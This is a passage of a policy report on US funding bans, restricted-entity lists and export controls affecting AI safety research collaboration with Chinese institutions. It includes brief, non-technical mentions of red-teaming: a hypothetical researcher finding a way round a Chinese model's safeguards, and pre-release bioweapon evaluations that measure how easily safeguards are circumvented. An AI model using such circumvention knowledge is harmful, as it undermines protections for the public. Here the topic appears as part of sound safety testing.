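OMB argues that a single standard would reduce national security risks across the government, and that Congress has already recognised such a risk at some agencies. Its notice does not describe any case in which a grant-funded collaboration caused harm, or estimate how many projects the ban would stop. Supporters of similar bills have offered more evidence. *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties* (Zhang, 2025) reports that John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, relies on his committee's investigations into Pentagon-funded work with Chinese partners and into joint institutes with links to the Chinese military. Those cases support restricting particular partners more than they support a ban that applies equally to Chinese groups studying AI deception and those designing radar.

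The Association of American Universities, which represents 69 research universities, made the most detailed objections (AAU, 2026). It complains that the definition of a covered country depends on several overlapping legal authorities, which different departments update at different times, and that universities would have no criteria, timetable or appeal process for exceptions. AAU expects universities to respond by giving up partnerships that the rule might allow. It asked OMB to withdraw the section or substantially revise it to include a single list of covered partners, protection for universities that had checked the list in good faith, and an exemption for existing grants.

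AAU also argues that OMB lacks the authority for such a ban, since Congress deliberately confined the Wolf Amendment to two agencies and to bilateral work with China. Congress had left a much wider ban out of a defence bill less than six months before OMB proposed its own. This helps AAU's case, although courts are often reluctant to read much into a bill that failed. AAU is less convincing when it calls the rule "duplicative" of existing security measures, because many of those measures require researchers to disclose foreign ties, and a researcher who has disclosed a joint project can often still carry it out.

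Stand Up for Science raised a further concern, that the restriction could cost grant-funded work its exemption from export controls.

OMB allowed 45 days for comments and refused AAU's request for more time. Kovac's *U.S. lawmakers push to put controversial OMB research grant rules on hold* reports that it received about half a million comments. Few of the best-known critics seem to have been thinking mainly about China. Most of the public anger concerned other provisions of the rewrite, which would let political appointees overrule scientific reviewers and make it easier to cancel grants. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected that the rule could politicise grants and harm rural communities and biomedical research. The number of comments therefore shows how unpopular the package was, but it is poor evidence of opposition to section 200.220.

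### The block until 11 December

OMB wanted the new rules to start on 1 October 2026, but Congress blocked them in the stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December. The Senate passed it 90 to 6 on 8 August. The House, which had earlier passed a version without the block, accepted the Senate's text 370 to 48 on 1 September, and President Trump signed it the next day, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). As with the Wolf Amendment, the margins were wide partly because members wanted to keep the government open.

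Section 157 of that law bars OMB from issuing or finalising the rule, or any substantially similar one, while the law is in force. It might not stop other agencies from adopting parts of the rule on their own. The American Institute of Biological Sciences' *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) reports that some were doing so in November. The National Science Foundation instead removed the provisions in its draft guidance that rested only on OMB's proposal, though it has its own separate ban.

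Congress had not extended the block by 7 December. *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an undated appeal to supporters, warned that none of the funding bills then proposed contained the block. Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* on 7 December that negotiators had ended the weekend without a deal. They were expected to release new funding and defence bills that day, and the Senate had scheduled a procedural vote for the evening.

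If the block lapses, section 200.220 will not take effect automatically. OMB would still have to finish considering the comments, publish a final rule and set a starting date, and opponents would probably sue. But a university planning a three-year project with a Chinese partner still has to plan for the chance that the money could become unusable halfway through.

### Three bills with the same aim

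The bill closest to OMB's rule is H.R. 8901, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), which Moolenaar introduced in the House ten days before OMB published its proposal. It would ban spending federal research money on collaboration with any organisation on a US restricted-entity list, or with anyone "associated with" such an organisation. The bill names 14 lists and lets the President and three cabinet secretaries add others. Unlike OMB's rule, it covers contracts as well as grants, and it defines collaboration. The definition includes co-authorship, sharing data or software, hosting a visiting scholar and jointly supervising a student.

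H.R. 8901 would ban funding for the Berkeley group's project only if its Chinese partner was on a list. Even then, an agency head could waive the ban if the project served a clearly defined scientific purpose that it could not reasonably achieve in any other way. This test is more forgiving than OMB's because the official could consider the project's value. The bill sets no penalty and leaves enforcement to guidance from the White House science office. It went to the House science committee and has apparently not advanced since.

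Moolenaar's earlier proposal, the *SAFE Research Act* (2025), was harsher because it would have restricted researchers based on their ties, not only how they used the money. No federal agency could have funded a university scientist who had an affiliation with a "hostile foreign entity", or whose research collaborator had one, at the time of applying or in the previous five years. Scientists who cut such ties within 90 days of the law's passage would not have been disqualified for ties from the previous five years. "Affiliation" covered any research or teaching relationship. A hostile entity was one in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that was on one of 12 lists, took part in a foreign talent programme, or was under government influence and supported activities such as cyber operations or the development of critical technologies. A large Chinese university with an AI department would have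 had trouble avoiding that definition.

Under the SAFE Research Act, a Berkeley researcher who used a charity's money to work with such a university could have been denied federal grants for years afterwards, even though the same project would comply with OMB's rule. Universities with partnerships of this kind would have lost all their Defense Department money. Applicants would have had to disclose five years of travel to the four countries and of conferences with organisations there. For five years after a grant ended, they would also have needed written permission to share unpublished results or "expertise" from it with a hostile entity. Most funding rules do not restrict the sharing of expertise.

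Moolenaar argued that American universities "should never be a pipeline for the Chinese Communist Party's military ambitions". University groups replied that some joint work with China, for example in global health, benefits Americans more than cutting all ties would. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, pointed out that the ban on teaching relationships contradicted exemptions in a 2022 law. The Asian American Scholar Forum feared biased enforcement against scientists of Chinese descent. The House passed the measure as part of its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version did not include it. Negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025, according to AAU and FYI, AIP's science-policy news service.

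The most severe of the three bills would apply regardless of who funded the work. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025, shortly after a capable, low-cost model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors. The bill would ban imports and exports of AI technology between the United States and China, as well as American investment in Chinese AI. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the same title, it would also make it a crime for researchers and universities to knowingly conduct AI research with Chinese "entities of concern" or pass research information to them. TechInformed (2025) put the maximum penalties at 20 years in prison, with fines of $1 million for a person and $100 million for a company.

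The bill has no evident exception for safety research. TechInformed reads it as forbidding Americans even to download DeepSeek's R1 model. If so, researchers in the United States could no longer test Chinese open-weight models for dangerous abilities, even though Americans would want to know the results. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argued that the bill could damage the American technical lead it was meant to protect. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and at the end of August 2026 PolicyRisk still listed its status as introduced. This bill and H.R. 8901 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless lawmakers attach them to a bill that passes first.

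### Limits in Horizon Europe

The European Union sets its limits in the terms of Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. The programme's regulation lets the European Commission restrict who may join projects that bear on the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. Chinese organisations may take part in many projects but normally have to fund themselves. Since the 2023–24 funding round, the Commission has excluded organisations established in China from "innovation actions", which build prototypes or test products close to the market. The 2026–27 round adds limits on research in some sensitive technologies. A basic study of how models deceive would not normally be an innovation action, but a trial of a safety-testing tool with industrial partners could be. If it were, a Chinese institute could not join even at its own expense. OMB's rule, by contrast, would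 let an American university keep its Chinese partner if the university found the money elsewhere. The European exclusion applies only within the project, so a professor with Horizon funding may still write a separate paper with a colleague in Shanghai.

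## Lists of restricted institutions and what they forbid

OMB's proposed rule would treat every Chinese state university alike. Two of the largest American research funders have instead chosen to ban work with particular institutions, using lists that the government already kept for other purposes. Three of these lists matter most to AI researchers. The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List to control exports. The Defense Department keeps a list of Chinese military companies (the Section 1260H list) and a list of foreign research institutions it distrusts (the Section 1286 list), each named after the clause that created it. Neither the Entity List nor the Section 1260H list was written to restrict research collaboration.

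### The Entity List

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. It can add an organisation by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. The committee needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that an organisation is acting against American national security or foreign policy, or may well do so. Those grounds cover much more than weapons, and in 2019 Commerce listed SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

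The list names research institutions as well as companies, government bodies and individuals (Northwestern University, 2025). Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an have been on it since 2001, according to *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026), an article on the Chinese medical website 丁香园.

Controlled exports to a listed organisation need a licence, and Commerce often announces in advance that it will probably refuse one. The requirement usually extends to ordinary items. An engineer in California can send much ordinary, unpublished software to an unlisted Chinese university without a licence, but would normally need one to send the same software to a listed institute.

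The restriction applies to what goes to the listed organisation. It does not stop an American from reading the organisation's papers, downloading its models, or publishing a paper with its researchers. Published research falls outside export controls, but the co-authors have to be careful about unpublished material they exchange while writing the paper.

In September 2025 Commerce extended the restrictions to any unlisted firm that is at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended this rule for one year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The rule was due to apply again from 10 November 2026 unless Commerce extended the suspension, so anyone dealing with a Chinese start-up has to check both its owners and the rule's current status. The rule does not extend restrictions from a listed company to its owners, so a university does not become restricted because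 Commerce has listed a company it partly owns.

### The Section 1260H list

Section 1260H of the 2021 defence law requires the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026), a company qualifies if Chinese military bodies own or control it, or if it contributes to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of making civilian science and industry also serve the armed forces.

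The evidence for such a contribution can be thin. The department has relied on a company's links to the industry ministry, state awards for promising small firms, and an address in a zone set aside for military-civil fusion. It may also list a parent company because of what a subsidiary does.

On 8 June 2026 the department added dozens of companies to the list, including Alibaba and Baidu, which develop two of China's best-known families of AI models. The list now covers nearly 200 companies. The department had published a similar version in February but withdrew it within an hour.

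By itself, a listing mainly restricts what the Pentagon buys. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has generally been barred from contracting with listed companies for goods, services or technology, and from 30 June 2027 it also may not buy their products through other suppliers. Other federal agencies may still buy from them. A listing does not prevent a Stanford researcher from studying Alibaba's Qwen models or writing a charity-funded paper with an Alibaba engineer.

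The one older exception is a 2022 law that bars companies on this list from receiving or taking part in any award from the technology directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. NSF's *Person or entity of concern prohibition* summarises the law. The directorate is only one part of NSF, but it funds the applied projects in which a company would be a natural partner.

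Companies can challenge a listing. The June update also named WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for others. The company sued, a federal court in Washington blocked the designation in August, and the department removed it from the list on 10 November, according to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security and Export Controls*. A university that checked a partner's status in June would be wise to check again.

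### The Section 1286 list

The Section 1286 list is the only one of the three that Congress designed with universities in mind. AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026) traces it to the defence law for 2019, which required the Defense Department to help universities protect their researchers from foreign interference. A later amendment required the department to list academic institutions in countries including China and Russia that had engaged in malicious practices or operated under the direction of military or intelligence services. The department has published the list since 2023.

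The first institutions listed included the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities with old ties to the arms industry, and some academies run by the Chinese military. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, the department began adding civilian universities in 2025. The 23 July 2026 update added Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong, which are among the country's most prominent universities. The list now has 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, 88 of them in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'* (2026).

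The department's announcement, reposted by Spotter Up (2026), gave one general reason for all 130. It said the department had confirmed that they engaged in activities that made the misappropriation of US-funded research more likely. Kharon gave more specific evidence in 2025, reporting that a national laboratory in Shanghai Jiao Tong's school of materials science had worked on hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles, and that at least five of the university's schools hold licences for "military quality" work. Fudan's school of microelectronics names military-civil fusion as a guiding goal, and the university has a partnership with Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a chip company that Commerce put on the Entity List in September 2025.

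This is serious evidence about missiles and chips, but it has little to do with either university's AI safety work. The department names the whole university, so the list can't reflect this difference.

Being on either of the Pentagon's two lists carries no penalty in itself. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that the lists are meant to "name and shame". The Section 1286 list did not bar anyone from working with Fudan until funders attached conditions to the list.

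### Where the main Chinese AI institutions stand

| Institution | List | Listed since |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, a developer of large AI models | Entity List | January 2025 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Entity List | March 2025 |
| Alibaba and Baidu | Section 1260H | 8 June 2026 |
| Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong | Section 1286 | 23 July 2026 |
| Tsinghua and Peking University | Apparently none | n/a |

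The first two had unusually close links with Western safety efforts. The Beijing Academy hosted the 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety that produced the red lines. Zhipu joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promises about testing and managing risk, at a summit in Seoul that May. Commerce listed both within a year, saying their work on advanced AI served China's military modernisation.

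In mid-July 2026, 丁香园 searched the lists and did not find Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan or Shanghai Jiao Tong under the university's own name. Nine days later, the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Reports on that update by Kharon and Times Higher Education do not name Tsinghua or Peking among the additions, though either would have been at least as newsworthy as the universities they do name. A laboratory or company belonging to an unlisted university can still be listed separately. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's guidance, *General Research Security Requirements*, warns of such a partial listing at Sichuan University.

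The status of two other institutions is less clear. The University of Illinois told its researchers that the July update had added the Chinese Academy of Sciences. If the listing covers the entire academy, which has more than a hundred institutes, it matters more than any other addition and would apply to Zeng Yi, who co-led the report on managing frontier risks. But Kharon and Times Higher Education do not mention the academy, and the entry may name only one of its parts. None of these accounts mentions the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is weak evidence that it is unlisted, since they name only a handful of the more than 25 institutions added.

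### How the Pentagon turned lists into a research ban

Funders first used the lists as warnings. The research office at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV) tells staff that agencies consult the lists when reviewing proposals, and may freeze an award or demand safeguards if a partner is listed. The project could still go ahead if the university managed the risk to the agency's satisfaction.

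Congress went further in the defence law for 2025 and renewed the measure in Section 215 of the defence law for 2026. According to the Department of War's (2026) guidance for its grant officers, the section bars the Pentagon from giving universities fiscal 2026 money for the specific purpose of doing fundamental research with an institution on the Section 1286 list or with that institution's employees. Fundamental research here means basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish. Section 215 thus restricts research that export law exempts because anyone will be able to read it.

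The assistant secretary for science and technology can waive the ban for a particular grant if doing so is in the interests of national security. This standard is easier to meet than NASA's "no risk" test, because the official can weigh a benefit against a risk. A safety project might have a case for a waiver, for instance, if it would show the Pentagon how Chinese models fail.

AIP's FYI describes Section 215 as a one-year extension. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would extend it again, judging by the section titles reproduced by Bill Sponsor. But the Pentagon does not depend on that renewal, because it has written a broader ban into its own policy. In January 2026 it decided to stop research awards that involve companies on the Section 1260H list, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. Hogan Lovells' *Department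 of War updates its research security decision matrix* reports that the Pentagon's new guidance for grant officers then named 13 "Prohibited Entity Lists", up from four in the 2025 edition. These include the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions list and a list of companies linked to forced labour. The policy has no end date, but a later official could withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

The policy also forbids universities from spending Pentagon money on fundamental research "using equipment from" a listed organisation. The guidance does not define equipment, so although a server made by a listed company would surely count, it is much less clear whether a downloaded copy of Qwen would. This matters to anyone who wants to test Chinese open-weight models on a Pentagon grant.

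Reviewers check a scientist's last five years of publications for co-authors at institutions that are on a list at the time of the review. A professor who wrote a paper with someone at Fudan in 2023, when Fudan was not on any list, now needs a plan to reduce the risk before receiving Pentagon money for an unrelated project.

In August 2026 the Department of War (2026) ordered 30 American universities to audit their ties with Section 1286 institutions and report by the end of the month. Times Higher Education reported that they had two weeks. To stay eligible for future federal research funding, the universities had to produce plans that included ending "problematic partnerships". The order covered all the foreign collaborations the department had identified, with no exception for those funded by others, so it put pressure on work that the funding ban does not cover.

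### The National Science Foundation's letter

NSF provides roughly a quarter of the federal money for basic research at American universities, so its rules affect far more computer scientists than NASA's do. In 2024 it moved towards case-by-case review, announcing a process for weighing the security risks of individual proposals, beginning with quantum technology. It moved away from this approach on 8 July 2026 in a letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (NSF 26-022).

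The letter announced that NSF will not fund research whose purpose is to collaborate with a listed organisation or its employees. The leading scientists on an NSF award ("senior/key personnel") also may not work with such an organisation on research that the award pays for. For as long as the award lasts, they may not hold a post at a listed organisation or accept research support from one, whatever the subject. Scientists and their universities will have to certify that they comply when they submit a proposal.

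The appendix to NSF's letter names 12 lists for the ban, according to both RPI and Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. The Pentagon uses 13, and H.R. 8901, the bill that would impose a similar ban across the government, names 14. NSF wrote that it was aligning itself with the Pentagon, but its appendix includes a Customs and Border Protection list that the Pentagon's guidance does not use, according to a summary by UCSF (the University of California, San Francisco).

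NSF does not appear to have brought the ban into force by early December 2026. The letter set no exact date, only a plan to start in fiscal 2027 together with new general guidance for grant holders. Universities expected the ban on 1 October, but Rebecca Keiser, NSF's acting chief of staff, told a congressional hearing in July that the policy still had to go through public comment, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*. The tie to the new guidance may explain the delay. NSF had drafted much of the guidance to match OMB's proposed grant rules (Cobb, 2026, *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*), and Congress then blocked those rules.

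The University of South Alabama told its staff in November that NSF was already applying the restrictions in some reviews of proposals and awards, so a scientist could lose a grant under the policy before it formally takes effect.

### One professor, two colleagues

Suppose an American professor wants to test whether a model still refuses dangerous requests after a long conversation. The paper will be public. The professor has a possible co-author at Fudan and another at Tsinghua, and neither has a second job at a listed organisation. The table shows whether, as of early December 2026, each funding source could pay for the professor's share of the work.

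| Source of money | With Fudan | With Tsinghua |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon grant | No, unless the Pentagon grants a waiver | Yes |
| NSF grant, before the ban starts | Probably, but a reviewer may object | Yes |
| NSF grant, after the ban starts | No | Yes |
| Private money | Yes | Yes |

The Pentagon's guidance for research it funds defines a forbidden collaboration as research that the proposal identifies and that the applicant plans to conduct with a listed organisation. If the professor proposes to work with Fudan, the grant officer has to refuse. If the professor and the Fudan colleague only decide to write the paper a year later, the definition does not clearly cover it, but few university lawyers would want to rely on that reading. In July the department warned that collaborating with anyone affiliated with a Section 1286 institution could harm a researcher's eligibility for federal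 funding.

Tsinghua is a safer partner but still requires some care. Because it is a state university, research funding from Tsinghua would count as money from a "foreign entity of concern" and trigger safeguards under the Pentagon's guidance. If the Tsinghua colleague also worked part-time for Baidu, the professor would be collaborating with an employee of a listed company, which could also raise the risk.

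Under NSF's ban, the professor could hold an NSF grant for one project and write the Fudan paper with a charity's money, because the letter forbids joint work only on research that the NSF award funds. But Fudan could not contribute to the professor's costs. UCSF advises that research support can be in kind, so free time on Fudan's computers might breach the rule. The professor would also have to turn down any post in Shanghai, even an honorary one, until the grant ended.

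If the paper is funded only with private money, none of the three lists forbids it. Fudan is on the Section 1286 list, which binds only those who take money from the funders that use it. But for up to five years, the paper would still come up when the Pentagon reviews a new proposal from the professor. If the colleague worked at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence instead, the two could still publish together, but the professor might need an export licence to send unpublished test code.

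OMB's rule would remove the distinction between the two universities. Tsinghua recently recruited Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, from Berkeley. Scientists with American grants could keep working with Yaghi under NSF's policy but not under OMB's, according to 华侨网's *损人不利己！美国NSF推新规，“几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), which relays reporting by the journal *Science*.

### Whether writing a paper together counts

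NSF's letter does not define research collaboration, so it is unclear whether coauthoring a paper always counts. This matters most for large papers whose authors barely work together. If forty experts each contribute a few pages to a survey of AI risks, and one of them is at Fudan, an American who wrote a different section on NSF-funded time may never have exchanged a message with that person.

US agencies differ on co-authorship with researchers at listed institutions. The Pentagon's guidance treats it as a reason to require safeguards but not, on its own, to refuse a proposal. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, is stricter. According to a *Science* report relayed by R&D World, one NIH institute required universities to promise that American scientists whose papers it had flagged would not work with their foreign co-authors again. Kevin Wozniak of COGR,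 an association that advises universities on federal research rules, told *Science* that co-authorship is not necessarily collaboration, but that NIH counts it as one factor in deciding whether a scientist has crossed the line.

Universities have begun to decide for themselves when a joint paper counts under the rule. UCSF treats one as a possible problem when it reflects "an ongoing or substantive research collaboration", so the forty experts would probably not be affected. RPI tells researchers to assume that any joint paper arising from NSF-funded work counts if a co-author represents a listed organisation. RPI's reading goes further than the letter requires, but a university could understandably prefer losing a paper to risking a lawsuit. The law firm Steptoe (2026) warns that a false certification could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which also covers reckless mistakes.

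### The arguments for and against

NSF argues that no safeguard on a joint project with these organisations is good enough, because the government has already decided that their behaviour justifies restrictions. It adds that using the same approach as the Pentagon will be more consistent and reduce paperwork. Moolenaar called the policy "commendable and commonsense", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). The committee complains that most research universities did not adopt such a standard voluntarily, despite years of warnings about listed partners.

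NSF's argument is weakest where it treats a listing as grounds for a research ban. Officials put an organisation on the Entity List to keep it from receiving certain American goods or technology. That does not show that a public paper written with one of its employees is dangerous. UCSF tells its staff that the lists come from different laws with different purposes. Hu Dingkun, writing in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, goes further in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), arguing that neither the Entity List nor the Section 1260H list forbids joint research and that NSF is reading both too broadly. He is right about the Entity List where published work is concerned. On Section 1260H, he overlooks a narrow exception, the existing exclusion from NSF's technology directorate.

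Supporters can reply that a funder may set stricter rules than the criminal law. NSF's position is that taxpayers should not pay for a professor's work with Fudan, not that the work is illegal. Judging each project on its merits is also difficult in practice, because a grant officer in Virginia cannot find out what a laboratory in Shanghai does with an idea once the paper is finished. Timothy Heath, a former China analyst for the US military and the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that civilian universities are becoming a greater security concern because they work increasingly closely with the armed forces. If he is right, it makes sense to look at the institution as well as the project.

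That argument is stronger for research on materials or chip design than for most safety research. A test of whether a model's safeguards hold is of little use to a missile designer, and the researchers who develop it usually want every developer to use it. Neither the Pentagon's policy nor NSF's letter makes an exception for such work. The Pentagon could allow it through a waiver, but only if an official is willing to argue that helping Fudan make its models safer is good for American security.

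American universities do not reject lists altogether. AAU had asked Congress to include Section 215 in the 2026 defence law. With a list, a researcher can at least find out for certain whether Tsinghua is restricted. Universities have difficulty with NSF's version because it consists of twelve separate lists, which several agencies update at different times, and because nobody knows exactly what activity it forbids. RPI tells its faculty not to try to check all twelve themselves.

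*Science* described the NSF policy as a ban on collaboration with "nearly all Chinese research institutions" in the opening of an article, which the Society of Environmental Journalists reproduced in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. This seems too strong, because China has about 3,000 colleges and universities and the lists contain hundreds of Chinese names, many of them companies. The ban would still cover a large share of the institutions where an American AI researcher is likely to find a partner.

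That share may grow. Denis Simon, a former executive vice chancellor of Duke Kunshan University, a Chinese-American joint venture, fears that Moolenaar will now be able to get any institution he likes onto the forbidden lists. Congress has already ordered a new survey of Chinese universities that do military research, which could supply candidates. Nikakhtar, who dealt with such powers in government, told Kharon that agencies tend to start with easy targets and then widen their restrictions. Tsinghua's absence from the lists in 2026 is therefore only moderately reassuring for anyone planning a three-year project there, since Shanghai Jiao Tong was also unlisted in June and was added about a month later.

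## Export controls on knowledge

The funding bans don't apply to an American professor who works with Tsinghua using a charity's money, but export law does, because it covers what people share with foreigners regardless of who paid for the work. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. They cover items with both civilian and military uses, including software and know-how. A separate set of State Department rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covers weapons.

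Export controls stop less AI safety research than their reputation suggests. They do not cover published work, and most unpublished work on AI models currently needs no licence unless it goes to a listed organisation. The large exception is testing for biological and similar dangers, where the controls can prevent even a British expert from taking part in an American company's tests.

### Technology, release and deemed exports

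The Commerce rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of proprietary information on how to produce the Nipah virus. An argument that governments should slow AI down is not technology, so these rules do not restrict who may make it or to whom.

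Technology can leave a country by email, in luggage or through conversation. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* reproduces for its researchers the definition of "release", which includes any oral or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person, in the United States or abroad. Letting a visitor inspect an item also counts as a release if the inspection reveals controlled technology.

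Releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's country of nationality. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. If Commerce controlled a large part of AI technology, many university departments would need licences to teach their own students to do research. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) cites a finding that foreign nationals made up 72% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences.

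The US Commerce Department keeps a control list of sensitive items. It labels everything else under its jurisdiction "EAR99". These items can usually go to China without a licence, unless the recipient is on the Entity List or the sender knows of certain military or weapons uses.

### Questions to ask before sending anything

The exclusions appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. As the text stood in August 2026, a researcher who wanted to share something with a Chinese colleague could work through it like this:

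1. Is it technology or software at all? If not, the rules do not apply.
2. Is it already public? Section 734.7 excludes unclassified technology and software that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction, for example from a library, an open conference or a website.
3. Is it on its way to publication? The same section excludes manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that a researcher sends to co-authors, editors, reviewers or conference organisers, at home or abroad, with the intention of making them public if accepted.
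4. Did it come out of fundamental research? Section 734.8 excludes the results of research in science, engineering or mathematics if researchers in the field ordinarily publish such results and this team is free to do so.
5. If none of these exclusions applies, is it on the control list, and who will receive it?
6. Could it help with a weapon or with military intelligence? This question remains even for someone whose material is public.

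An American can send the draft of a joint paper to a co-author at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the Entity List, as long as the authors intend to publish what is in it. This does not extend to code that they used for the experiments but plan to keep private. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts as fundamental research even if no journal ever accepts it.

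Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research from export controls, but not everything used to produce them. If a company lends a university its unpublished code for an open experiment, the exclusion covers the results but not the code. The section does not require researchers to work at a university, so a team at Google DeepMind can do fundamental research if it is free to publish.

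### How the exclusion fails

Once a company decides to keep a result secret, the result becomes subject to export rules. This is true whether the company withholds it because the result is dangerous or because it is a trade secret.

These rules could be harder on safety researchers who are more careful. Suppose an American finds a way round the safeguards on a model made by Zhipu, another company on the Entity List. If the American plans to publish the method, sending an advance copy to researchers at Zhipu may well fall within the exclusions. If the method seems too dangerous ever to publish, a private warning with enough detail to fix the problem could need a licence.

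Research can keep its exclusion from export controls if a sponsor's review before publication is narrow. The sponsor may check that a paper does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied, and may briefly delay publication to protect a patent. The research loses the exclusion if the sponsor can veto the findings. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warns its staff that a project does not qualify if the sponsor or the government has to approve publication. Many AI companies review their employees' papers for commercial and safety reasons, so their unpublished findings probably remain subject to export controls until the company approves them. Work qualifies again once the restriction ends. Researchers who voluntarily submit a paper to the US government for review before publication also keep the exclusion if they then publish in line with that review.

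LBNL also warns that a team loses the exclusion if it accepts limits on which nationalities may join the project. This lends some support to Stand Up for Science's fear that OMB's proposed grant rule could make university research lose the exclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats limits on the participation of foreigners "or other categories of persons" as an example of a national security control, and a ban on working with anyone at a Chinese state university looks rather like one. However, government-funded work can still qualify if the team has complied with such controls and is free to publish, so finished papers would probably keep the exclusion. Unpublished drafts and code are less certain, and the same uncertainty applies under the Pentagon's and the National Science Foundation's bans on listed partners.

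### Five things a researcher might share

The table applies these questions to an American sender as of early December 2026, with Tsinghua as the unlisted partner and the Beijing Academy as the listed one.

| What the American shares | With Tsinghua | With the Beijing Academy |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of an alignment paper | No licence | No licence |
| Open weights | No licence | No licence |
| Unreleased weights of a frontier model | Probably no licence | Licence |
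| Unpublished test of whether a model can help make a pathogen | Licence, if the test contains controlled technology | Licence |
| Private explanation of how a safeguard works | Probably no licence | Licence |

*Open weights* count as published only if the public can download them and pass them on. Some developers release weights only to approved applicants and forbid them to share copies. Those weights are available to researchers but probably not published in the legal sense, so they belong in the next row.

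Export rules for unreleased model weights have changed twice in two years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which put the weights of certain advanced closed models on the control list for the first time. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the entry as a worldwide licence requirement for closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and lawyers were unsure which parts still applied.

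Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the entry for model weights, 4E091. Secret weights held in the United States are still subject to the regulations, but they are now classified as EAR99 unless another entry covers them. Read literally, export law would let OpenAI send the weights of its best model to Tsinghua without asking permission, though OpenAI has obvious commercial reasons not to.

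Commerce could quickly end this freedom by restoring a control on model weights without waiting for public comments. In May 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee also voted 43 to 3 for a bill allowing licence requirements on AI systems that pose a serious national security risk, but it never became law. Brookings warned that the bill's definition of these systems could arguably cover most advanced AI.

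Outsiders can also test a model without receiving its weights. The bureau has long held that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software that stays on an American server, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the Washington law firm Wiley Rein. The users must not be able to download the software, and they must not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. A company could therefore let a Tsinghua team probe an unreleased model through a restricted connection, but it would have to make sure that the model's answers did not contain controlled technology.

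In the *private explanation* case, an engineer at Anthropic might tell a Tsinghua professor by telephone how the company's filters catch dangerous requests, including unpublished details. The exclusions do not cover this oral release of unpublished know-how, but the control list appears to have no entry aimed at AI safeguards. The call would therefore normally need no licence, unless the professor also worked for a listed organisation or the engineer explained which steps in making a toxin the filter looks for. The engineer's confidentiality agreement is a more likely obstacle than export law.

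### Tests for biological weapons

The rules are much stricter for biology. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each disclosed that their advanced models often exceeded human experts' biological expertise. Before a release, testers ask the model short questions, hold long conversations with it about weapon design, and give it multistep tasks that require designing a pathogen's genetic sequence and drafting the laboratory protocol. They also record how easily a user can get around the safeguards.

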